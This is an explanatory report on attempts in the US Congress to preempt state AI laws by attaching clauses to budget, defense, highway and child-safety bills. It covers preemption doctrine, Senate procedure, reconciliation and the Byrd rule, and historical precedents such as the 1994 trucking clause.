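# Attaching AI preemption to must-pass and popular bills in the US Congress

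## Preemption, riders and must-pass bills

Preemption is the principle in American law by which a federal law overrides a state or local law on the same matter. Since May 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to use it against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them have written bills solely about AI. They have also repeatedly tried to add a preemption clause to a larger bill that seemed likely to pass anyway, first a budget bill, then the annual defense bill, then a package of child-safety measures. The clause's wording determines which state laws it would override, and whether it passes depends on House and Senate procedure.

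### How a federal law displaces a state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when a state's constitution or statutes conflict with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal primer for members of Congress, divides the Supreme Court's cases into express and implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains language that overrides state law. It is implied when no such language covers the state law in question, but a court infers from the federal statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace that law. Courts draw that inference when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety. They also draw it when state and federal law conflict, either because a company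 cannot obey both or because the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

In either kind of case, judges ask what Congress intended, and they look mainly at the text. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. But the Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it covers express preemption clauses. Anyone drafting or opposing an AI preemption clause therefore has to assume that its exact wording will matter a great deal.

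To see what the different kinds of clause do, suppose the fictional state of Jefferson requires any company that trains a very large AI model to report a serious safety incident to the state within three days and to hire an outside auditor every year.

Congress might respond by setting a federal minimum, called a floor. Its statute would give companies fifteen days to report an incident and let states require more. Jefferson's three-day deadline and its audit would stand. In a neighboring state that had allowed thirty days, companies would now have to report within the federal fifteen. The Clean Water Act sets this kind of floor. ChangeLab Solutions explains that the act overrides state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal one and permits stricter ones.

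A ceiling keeps the fifteen-day rule but bars states from going further. Jefferson loses its three-day deadline and its audit, even though a company could comply with the state and federal rules at once. The Supreme Court read the federal meat-inspection statute this way in 2012. That statute bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, so the Court struck down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses even though slaughterhouses could follow both sets. But under two other statutes with similar wording, the Court has let states impose requirements that match the federal ones and add their own damages remedy, so Jefferson could perhaps copy the fifteen-day rule and let injured residents sue over a breach.

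In a moratorium, Congress forbids states to enforce their AI laws for a set period, say ten years, and need not write any reporting rule of its own. Jefferson's statute remains law, but the state cannot enforce it, and no federal deadline replaces it, so the company need not report to anyone. When the ten years end, Jefferson can enforce its law again unless Congress has extended the ban.

The clause in the 2025 budget bill was of this last type. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, describes it as a decade-long moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems. The clause was unusual by historical standards. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of federal decisions on new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and finds that Congress typically replaces the state rules it removes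 with a federal rule. Congress did this even when it moved quickly against a single state. Less than a month after Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws but included a far weaker federal labeling standard.

Real proposals mix these types. A ceiling can have a sunset, a date on which it expires. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, chose a time limit for their draft, which Roll Call covered in June 2026 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a one-page guide from Duke University (2022), a floor is an express preemption clause with an exception for stricter state laws.

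That exception is a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. The Obernolte–Trahan draft had a broad one. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the draft would have preempted state rules specifically on AI model development but spared laws "of general applicability" and laws on what happens after a model's release, such as its distribution and use. Under that draft, Jefferson could still prosecute an AI company under the fraud law that covers every business and regulate a hospital that uses a chatbot. Its audit rule would probably be preempted because it targets the companies that build models.

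A state law can appear to fall within a savings clause and still be preempted. The law on these clauses is not well developed, as Adkins and colleagues note, and cases depend on precise wording. In 2002 the Supreme Court let a lawsuit over boat safety go ahead because the federal statute preempted only "a law or regulation", which the Court read as statutes and agency rules, not the duties that courts develop through judgments. The statute's savings clause, which preserved liability "at common law", supported that reading. Two years earlier, in a case against Honda, the Court had relied on a similar clause to find that a car-safety statute did not expressly preempt the plaintiff's claims, but it then held that federal law impliedly preempted them.

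### The ordinary path of a bill

A preemption clause has no effect unless it becomes law, and most AI bills do not get far. A new bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the committee's chair picks the few bills that will get a hearing or a markup (the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it). A majority of the committee can then send the bill to the full chamber, which may still take no action on it for the rest of the two-year Congress.

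In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide what comes to a vote. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires support from two-thirds of the members voting. Otherwise, they ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, to write terms of debate for the bill. Once the House adopts those terms, a simple majority can pass the bill.

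Passing an ordinary bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority close debate. A minority can therefore delay a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. Supporters can overcome it through cloture, which requires sixteen senators to sign a motion and, two session days later, three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 senators, to vote to limit debate. Supporters now often need the same three-fifths just to bring a bill to the floor. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and 2026, so even a united party needed seven more votes for an ordinary AI bill.

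Both chambers must then agree to identical text, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and seldom succeeds. The veto will matter more from January 2027, when Democrats are due to hold both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) while President Trump remains in office. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI legislation will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation.

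Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was still hard to reach.

### Vehicles, riders and three routes

According to a guide from Senator Bingaman's office, the usual way to advance a bill stuck in a Senate committee is to offer its whole text as an amendment to another bill that has already reached the floor and is likely enough to pass that it can serve as a "vehicle" for other provisions. This is easy in the Senate because amendments there usually don't have to relate to the bill they amend. House rules require amendments to stay on the subject, but the majority can waive that requirement when it sets the terms of debate.

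The U.S. Senate's glossary entry *rider* describes the term as an informal word for an amendment unrelated to a bill's subject, or for an amendment to a spending bill that changes the permanent law behind a program. Riders tend to be attached to must-pass bills, which the Senate's entry on the *"must pass" bill* defines as vitally important measures that Congress must enact, such as the annual money bills. The Constitution doesn't require Congress to pass any of them. "Must-pass" refers to what members believe would happen if the bill failed, which for a funding bill is a government shutdown.

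Supporters of AI preemption have tried must-pass bills first. The 2025 budget bill also appealed to them because it moved under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. When that attempt failed, House leaders turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* reported late that year that they planned to insert preemption language there. Because the NDAA is annual, supporters can try again after a failed attempt. The fiscal 2027 bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Congress often finishes the defense bill in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the seating of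 the new Congress in January.

Sponsors of preemption can also attach it to a popular bill, which gives other members something they want in return for accepting the clause. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House was negotiating such a trade in June 2026. Congress would block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (on unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness) and federal age verification. Some months earlier, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) had identified a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as a possible vehicle for a combined package. This route is weaker because popularity doesn't create a deadline. If the bargain collapses, no agency closes, and members can still tell voters they supported child safety.

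A stand-alone AI bill has no deadline or popular companion bill to help it pass. It needs its own committee time and its own 60 votes in the Senate, so its sponsors have to win over some of the people who dislike preemption. For example, the Obernolte–Trahan draft, described in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), paired preemption with provisions to write existing federal AI programs into law, and its three-year limit and savings clause were concessions to the states. Even so, a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

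### Why preemption of AI law is contested

States have passed most of the binding rules on AI in the United States, and Congress has passed few. In 2024, according to a count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, 41 states enacted 107 laws directly about AI. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* calls state laws the only enforceable guardrails against AI-driven discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse. This is somewhat overstated, because general federal statutes on fraud and civil rights also apply to companies that use AI. But it is close to right for rules written specifically for developers of powerful models, and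 a clause that removed those state rules without a federal replacement would leave very few such rules in force.

Supporters of preemption answer that a developer sells the same model in every state, so differing state rules raise costs for everyone, and that one large state could set policy for the whole country. Opponents reply that nobody yet knows which rules work, so it is useful for states to try different ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in September 2025 that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, but that the feared conflict between state laws had not appeared. The evidence since then has been mixed. Colorado, their one example of a state with sweeping duties for developers, replaced its law in May 2026 with what Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes as a notice-based version. But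 California and New York have enacted laws on the most advanced models. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating more, six months after the president warned them not to.

### Attempts from May 2025 to December 2026

Three of the entries are not bills: the executive order, the White House framework and the Federal Trade Commission's statement. Their dates come from Broadband Breakfast.

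- **22 May 2025:** The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate strikes the moratorium from the bill.
- **November 2025:** House Republican leaders look to the annual defense bill as the next vehicle.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
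- **18 December 2025:** The defense bill becomes law without a preemption clause.
- **December 2025:** Senator Blackburn puts forward the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a single national framework.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House sends Congress a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **4 June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan's draft proposes three years of preemption for laws on model development.
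- **10 June 2026:** News breaks of the White House offer to trade preemption for online-safety laws.
- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts some state AI laws.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan calls for floor preemption in the FRONTIER Act, the bill that she and Obernolte sponsor.
- **Early December 2026:** No general preemption of state AI laws has passed, and Democrats prepare to take over both chambers in January.

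## How attaching a provision changes its chances of becoming law

Attaching a clause that overrides state AI laws to a larger bill, such as a highway bill, changes its chances of becoming law even if its wording stays the same. It changes who decides whether the clause comes to a vote, and what a member who dislikes the clause must give up to vote no.

### From a bill to a clause in a package

Unlike the sponsor of a stand-alone bill, the sponsor of a clause mainly has to persuade the few people who write the larger bill, usually party leaders and the relevant committee chairs. They have great freedom to decide what goes in. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel and became law as a 900-page overhaul of health insurance, as the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson recount in LegBranch's *Machine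 learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

Negotiators can add a clause after both chambers have voted. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they may appoint a conference committee to reconcile them. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman 2006) found that these committees increasingly added provisions that neither chamber had passed and removed some that both had, and that Congress almost always enacted the result. Formal conferences have since become rare, and leaders now more often settle the final text in private talks, as they do on the defense bill.

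Members then vote on the whole text. House leaders can bring up a bill on terms that forbid amendments, and neither chamber can amend a conference report. The House can also vote on two measures separately and join them afterward, which lets members support one and oppose the other. Meinke (2016) counted nine uses of this procedure in the 2009–2010 Congress and none in the 2001–2002 Congress. Leaders choose whether to use it, so it does little to help members who want a separate vote that their leaders oppose.

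Like members of Congress, the president must accept or reject a bill as a whole, because the Constitution does not allow a veto of only part of it. A 1996 statute let the president cancel individual spending items and certain tax breaks, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. Even that statute would not have covered a preemption clause, which is neither a spending item nor a tax break.

A clause added late also tends to miss the committee hearing where state officials or outside experts might have pointed out a problem. In late 2004, members discovered that a huge spending bill would have let certain congressional staff look at individual tax returns, with no criminal penalty for revealing what they saw. According to Roll Call's *When Congress Acts In the Dark of Night, Everyone Loses* (2004), apparently nobody had intended this, and the Senate held up the bill until the language was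 removed. That clause was short and plainly alarming. A preemption clause may be harder to catch, because most of its effect can come from a definition that looks harmless.

### The vote arithmetic

In a hypothetical Senate of 100 members, ending debate takes 60 votes. A preemption clause has 45 supporters and 55 opponents, so it fails as a separate bill. A popular package without the clause has 70 supporters and 30 opponents.

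Leaders now add the clause to the package. Of the 70 senators who support the package, 32 dislike the clause, but 26 of them still vote yes because they want the package more than they want to stop preemption. The other 6 vote no. Two senators who opposed the package like the clause enough to switch to yes. The package passes with 70 − 6 + 2 = 66 votes, and the clause becomes law even though 55 of the 100 senators oppose it.

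If the opponents care more, and 15 of the 32 would vote no, the package falls to 57 votes. The leaders would lose the whole bill over one clause, so they drop the clause and get their 70 votes back. They would also drop it if the opponents were no more determined than before but the package itself were less popular.

| Case | Votes for package alone | Supporters lost | Opponents gained | Votes with clause | Result at 60 votes |
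|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild opposition, popular package | 70 | 6 | 2 | 66 | Clause passes |
| Strong opposition, popular package | 70 | 15 | 2 | 57 | Leaders drop clause |
| Mild opposition, narrower package | 62 | 6 | 2 | 58 | Leaders drop clause |

In general, let *Y* be the votes for the package without the clause, *L* the supporters it loses because of the clause, *G* the opponents it gains because of the clause and *T* the votes needed. The package passes with the clause in it if *Y* − *L* + *G* ≥ *T*. The 45 votes the clause would get on its own do not appear in the formula, because the clause affects the total only through members who change their vote on the package because of it. In a reconciliation bill, where *T* is a simple majority, the 58 votes in the last row would be enough if the clause survived the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike non-budgetary provisions.

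This assumes there is no separate vote on the clause. If one senator can force a vote on an amendment to remove it, the original 55 opponents can take it out and then vote for the package. A preemption clause that a majority opposes therefore needs to be protected from amendments as well as attached to a popular bill.

The leaders also have to guess *L* before the vote. Opponents have an incentive to exaggerate how many of them would vote the package down, and how they actually vote depends on what they expect to happen if it fails. Many will give in if a no vote would close the government for weeks, but they risk little by voting no if they expect leaders to return the next day with the same package minus the clause. A deadline that Congress can easily postpone therefore gives the clause's sponsors less leverage than the label "must-pass" suggests.

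### What research on legislative hitchhikers found

Attachment is an ordinary way to make law. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) searched two decades of legislation for what they call hitchhikers, bills that become law as provisions of other bills. Their software compared the wording of bills, much as a plagiarism checker does, to find whole bills that reappeared inside a different law of the same Congress.

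About half of the bills that became law did so as part of other bills. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. Counting bills enacted inside others doubled the number of members who had at least one bill become law, and the added members were much more likely to be in the minority party or to hold no leadership post.

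The three political scientists write in their LegBranch summary that a typical Congress has 10,000 bills, of which only about 300 become law. If those 300 are the bills that pass under their own numbers, hitchhikers, which are enacted inside other bills, add roughly 300 more and raise the success rate from about 3 percent to about 6 percent. Attachment would then roughly double the number of bills that become law, but about 94 percent would still fail.

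*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation*, an earlier study by Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, applied the same kind of matching to each section of the Affordable Care Act and found hundreds of links to other bills. Many of those bills came from Republicans, although no Republican voted for the act. One Republican-sponsored provision, on nursing home transparency, came out of years of bipartisan committee work.

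Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, extended the idea to cosponsorship and amendments to gauge how productive House members are. They cite Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat. None of the 41 bills she sponsored in the Congress of 2007–2008 became law, but text from her bills entered other members' bills three times, and two of those bills passed.

Omnibus bills combine many subjects in one measure. Krutz concludes in *Hitching a Ride* that, whatever their political uses, they are an efficient way around disputes between committees and threats of a presidential veto. Both obstacles matter for AI. Several committees can claim the subject, and from January 2027 a Democratic Congress could try to put AI safety rules into a bill that President Trump needs, because he would veto them as a separate bill. Leaders also bypass committees or rewrite their bills before the floor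 vote, a wider change described in Barbara Sinclair's *Unorthodox Lawmaking*, the standard book on the subject. In their study of non-spending laws inside omnibus spending bills, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) distinguish between how far a process departs from the formal steps and how far party leaders control it. For example, a package can skip a markup and still contain text that ordinary committee members wrote.

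The figure "half of all enacted bills" does not give the odds that a preemption clause will be enacted. The matching software finds bills that were added to other legislation, but it has no record of clauses that sponsors offered in private and leaders refused, so it cannot give a success rate for attempts. The totals also do not separate a bill renaming a research program from one that half the Senate strongly opposes. Casas and colleagues counted only complete bills, which leaves out clauses that negotiators wrote directly into the package. Nobody can observe whether a hitchhiker bill would have passed alone if it had been given floor time.

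One of their suggestions counts against preemption. They think hitchhikers are probably more likely to be judged on policy than on party advantage, because few people notice them. In the formula, most hitchhikers probably have an *L* close to zero. AI preemption, however, has been widely noticed since the first attempt in 2025.

### The case for packaging and the case against it

Defenders of packages can point to bargains that would otherwise never happen. Suppose 40 senators badly want preemption and a different 40 badly want child-safety rules, while each group mildly dislikes the other's measure. Each measure would fail alone, but together they could get 80 votes because all 80 senators would prefer the pair to nothing. The White House sought such a trade in June 2026. The trade would fail with separate votes, because the group whose measure passed first could then break its promise to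 support the other. Packaging also lets members pass provisions when the leadership would never give them a bill of their own, as the hitchhiker counts suggest.

The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* makes the opposing case. It compares an omnibus bill to the last train out of the station, with people inside and outside Congress pressing party leaders to let one more item aboard. Items get in because of the timetable, and members have little chance to examine them. Voters also can't check why a senator voted for a package, so the senator can tell one audience that the vote was for airports and another that it was for preemption.

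The defense is strong for a provision like the nursing-home one, which committees had worked on for years and lacked only a bill to carry it. It is weaker for a clause that most members oppose, because the package protects the clause from a vote it would lose. Attaching such a clause can still be defensible if its supporters care far more about it than its opponents do. But in that case someone should have shown what each side gains and loses, and a clause added late without a hearing skips the stage where this would normally be required.

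### Trucking preemption in the 1994 aviation bill

Congress has passed sweeping preemption by attaching it to a bill on another subject. The Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, which President Clinton signed in August 1994, mainly funded airports, but one section ended most state economic regulation of trucking. About forty states then had some control over what trucking companies charged for trips within the state or where they could operate.

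The clause became broader as the bill moved through Congress. A court had ruled that Federal Express, legally an airline, was free of California's trucking rules, while competitors that were legally trucking companies had to obey them. The House bill did not address this, and the Senate's version gave relief only to freight carriers with ties to airlines. The conference committee then extended the relief to trucking companies in general. Grossman later criticized this practice, which fits the first row of the table because members who would have liked to keep state trucking rules would have had to vote against a bill for airports.

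Congress borrowed the operative words from its 1978 airline deregulation statute. A state may not enforce a law "related to a price, route, or service" of a company that carries goods by truck. Listed exceptions preserve state authority over matters such as vehicle safety, insurance and the routes of hazardous cargo.

In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008), the Supreme Court considered how broadly those words apply. Maine had passed a law in 2003 to stop children from buying tobacco by mail order. It required tobacco sellers to use a delivery company that checked the recipient's age. It also treated delivery companies as knowing that a package contained tobacco if, for example, the sender was on a state list of unlicensed sellers. Trucking associations sued.

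The Supreme Court ruled for them without dissent. Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, reasoned that Maine was in effect deciding what services a delivery company must offer, and that if Maine could do this, every other state could too, each with its own checking procedure. Maine argued that its law protected public health, but the Court answered that Congress had listed exceptions and public health was not among them. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but doubted that the Congress of 1994 had foreseen the problem of children buying tobacco over the internet. She urged Congress to fill the gap, which it did two years later with a statute on tobacco deliveries.

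The Court said in *Rowe* that the clause would not override state laws with only a remote connection to trucking, and in 2013 it let a man sue a towing company over the disposal of his car because the company was no longer transporting it. But a clause that Congress wrote to free truckers from price controls still overrode a child-protection law fourteen years later, an effect that nobody voting on airport grants in 1994 could have considered. An AI clause with similarly loose wording and few exceptions would carry the same risk, especially since AI changes faster than trucking.

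### Driverless cars, 2017 to 2026

Supporters of driverless cars have been looking for a bill to carry their preemption provision for much longer. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have barred states from setting their own standards for the design and performance of automated vehicles, but let them keep control of matters such as licensing and insurance. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Several Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein of California, then blocked it from passing quickly. They objected that it was too weak on safety, and some wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration.

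In 2018 the sponsors of AV START tried to attach it to a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's programs, and later to year-end spending legislation. Both attempts failed, and AV START expired when that Congress ended.

Vote counts alone do not explain this, since the aviation bill passed the Senate that October by 93 votes to 6 and could have lost thirty supporters and still reached 60. The more likely explanation is that negotiators from both parties have to agree on a package before anyone votes on it, and any of them can refuse an item. A few determined senators can also use up days that leaders don't have before a deadline. A clause may therefore need near consensus among the negotiators, even when a much smaller majority would be enough on the floor.

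The idea returned in 2026 in two forms. One was a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it in February by 12 votes to 11. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a cosponsor and voted no, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported, though she predicted that the two parties would eventually agree.

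Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would preempt state laws requiring a driver in commercial vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reported that manufacturers of autonomous vehicles were spending more on lobbyists as Congress drafted the highway bill. In May, the leaders of the House transportation committee put a version of Fong's framework into that bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would authorize $580 billion over five years. The committee approved the whole bill 62 to 2, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

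The difference between the 12–11 and 62–2 votes is probably due in part to packaging, since few members of a transportation committee want to vote against roads. But these were different committees voting on different vehicles, and the truck language had bipartisan backing. Observers also disagree about how far that language reaches. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) describes a provision buried in a must-pass bill that would stop states from setting safety standards for self-driving trucks and buses. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by lawyers at Sidley, says more cautiously that it could preempt at least some state and local rules. Marquette's *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (2026) reports that large trucking companies praised the language, while an advocate for small operators objected to it.

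Then the highway bill itself stalled. In June, senators said progress was slow because several Senate committees share authority over highways (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). The existing programs were due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap measure, leaving the long-term bill for the lame-duck session. Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, notes that no Congress has ever renewed these programs on time. Highway funding is nearly compulsory, but a short extension keeps the money flowing without a five-year bill or any of its provisions.

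*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that by August states were writing their own rules for autonomous trucks as companies moved from testing to regular use. The Trump administration was meanwhile working on federal requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Each new state rule gives another legislature something to defend against preemption, but it also strengthens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

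The full House had still not voted on the highway bill in early November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely in the fewer than twenty working days left. On 23 November the South Valley Ledger, an automated local news site in Utah, still reported that authority for highway programs would lapse on 11 December unless Congress acted (*The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11*, 2026). Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat in line to chair the House transportation committee in January, introduced the bill with the committee's Republican chair and wants to use it as the starting point for 2027. Up to a third of the committee's seats will change hands first. If the new members accept Larsen's plan, they will start with a text that already contains the trucking clause, and opponents of the clause will need the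 votes to remove it.

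## Budget reconciliation and the wireless precedents

Reconciliation lets a party pass a budget bill through the Senate without the 60 votes that an ordinary bill needs. The Byrd rule largely limits such a bill to spending and revenue, which a clause overriding state law usually doesn't address. But in 1993 Congress used a reconciliation bill to end state control over mobile-phone prices, three decades before supporters of an AI moratorium tried the same procedure.

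### From a budget resolution to a final vote

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, a fiscal plan that both chambers adopt and the president does not sign. The resolution includes instructions to particular committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), each instruction sets a dollar target for spending, revenue or the debt limit, but cannot require the committee to adopt particular policies. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* covers a resolution that instructed two committees in each chamber to write legislation adding no more than $70 billion apiece to deficits over ten years. If a committee gets no instruction, the bill cannot include anything in its jurisdiction. Sponsors of a preemption clause therefore need the resolution to instruct a committee with jurisdiction over the clause before anyone drafts the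 bill.

The committees send their parts to the budget committees, which combine them without substantive changes. On the Senate floor, opponents cannot filibuster the motion to take up the bill, and total debate on it is limited to 20 hours. A simple majority can then pass it. The 1993 bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Gore breaking the tie and no Republican in favor. Of the 29 reconciliation bills that Congress considered from 1980 to 2025, 24 became law, which helps explain why sponsors want to attach other measures to them.

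After the 20-hour limit on debate runs out, senators can keep offering and voting on amendments, usually with two minutes of discussion each, in a session called a vote-a-rama. The Senate planned one in June 2026 on immigration enforcement funding, according to CBS News' *Senate to hold "vote-a-rama" on ICE funding ahead of final passage*.

In reconciliation, leaders cannot prevent a separate vote on an unpopular clause, so the 55 opponents in the earlier hypothetical Senate could remove it and still pass the bill.

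### The Byrd rule

In the early 1980s, committees began filling reconciliation bills with unrelated provisions. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 of them in one bill in 1985, and the Senate adopted his rule against the practice by 96 votes to 0. Congress made it permanent in 1990, and it now stands at 2 U.S.C. 644. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out, a provision is "extraneous" if it does any of the following:

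- It changes neither outlays (money the Treasury pays out) nor revenues, including through the terms and conditions for paying or collecting money.
- It costs money when the committee responsible has missed its target.
- It lies outside that committee's jurisdiction.
- It has budget effects that are "merely incidental" to its other effects.
- It adds to the deficit after the years that the bill covers, without savings elsewhere in the same part of the bill.
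- It changes Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

Many of the disputes are over the phrase "merely incidental", which requires comparing a provision's effect on the budget with its other effects. A provision can fail this test even if it saves a very large sum. In 2015 the House voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most people have health insurance. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its own rules, accepted that repealing this requirement and a similar one for employers would save about $147 billion over ten years, but she advised that the savings were small beside a policy covering some 270 million people. Senate Republicans then left the requirement in place and cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. She advised that this was allowed because a tax penalty is budgetary by nature, although it would have made little difference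 to a person deciding whether to buy insurance.

A 2021 amendment to raise the federal minimum wage is a closer parallel to AI preemption because it would have changed the rules for private businesses. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a nearly identical measure would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years and directly affect the pay of 17 million workers. The amendment failed the "merely incidental" test.

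The rule applies only if a senator raises a point of order, a formal objection to particular words. The presiding officer rules on it with the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, those words are removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Sixty senators can waive the rule or overturn the ruling, but a clause with 60 supporters would hardly need reconciliation. From late 1985 to 2022, 73 of 83 points of order succeeded at least in part, and the Senate rejected 60 of 69 motions to waive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022).

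Senators settle many disputes before the debate, when their staff argue over the text with the parliamentarian in what they call a "Byrd bath". Sponsors often rewrite or drop what she advises against. These private rewrites create no formal precedent, so sponsors have few published rulings to guide them. The Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* (2025) calls the decisions "highly subjective" and asks for full transparency from the parliamentarian. Elizabeth MacDonough has held the post since 2012. Senators can ignore her advice, and the majority leader can replace her. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reports that President Trump demanded her replacement in June 2026, after she advised against $1 billion in Secret Service money connected to a planned White House ballroom and against a voter-ID proposal. The Republican majority leader,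 John Thune, defended her.

### A ban on state laws and a condition on federal money

Suppose a reconciliation bill said only that no state may enforce a law regulating AI. Federal spending and revenue would stay the same, so any senator could object that the clause has no budget effect. Its sponsors might answer that AI companies would grow faster and pay more tax. Even if the Congressional Budget Office agreed, the extra revenue would look incidental to a national policy change, much like the savings from repealing the insurance requirement.

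Suppose the bill instead creates a $500 million fund for state computing projects, open only to states that do not enforce such laws. The fictional state of Jefferson, which requires AI companies to hire outside auditors, would qualify for $10 million if it stopped enforcing that requirement. If it keeps enforcing it, Jefferson loses the money and the Treasury may spend $10 million less. The restriction on state law is now an eligibility rule, and the Congressional Research Service notes that such rules typically count as terms and conditions of spending. One check is whether deleting the condition would change the bill's estimated cost. If other states would take Jefferson's share, the fund pays out $500 million either way and the condition again looks extraneous.

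The condition must also pass the "merely incidental" test, and opponents could argue that $500 million is trivial compared with the regulation of a whole industry. The condition also achieves less than a ban, because Jefferson's law remains valid and the state can turn down the money if it cares more about audits. A larger fund would help the sponsors on both points, because the budget effect would be bigger and refusal would cost states more, but Congress would have to find the money.

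Supporters of voter-ID rules considered the same device in 2026. After MacDonough's advice, *$50M in REAL ID Grants Could Help Pass SAVE America Act* (Lucas, 2026) described a grant program as a possible way to pass parts of their bill. Within a week, *House GOP mulls bundling 'mandatory' SAVE America Act policy into budget bill* (Bullis, 2026) reported that hard-liners wanted mandatory rules in the House version. They could include such rules because the Byrd rule does not bind the House. But a senator could still object to them later, and a House bill with too much extraneous matter can lose its protection from the filibuster.

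The reconciliation bill that Republicans hoped to pass before losing their majorities was in trouble by 19 November 2026. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that hours of Senate Republican meetings had produced no clear plan, and Santaliz (2026) ran under the headline *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*. From January 2027 Democrats will decide whether Congress adopts a budget resolution, so Republicans who want AI preemption will need Democratic help to use reconciliation until at least 2029.

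### Mobile phones in the 1993 budget act

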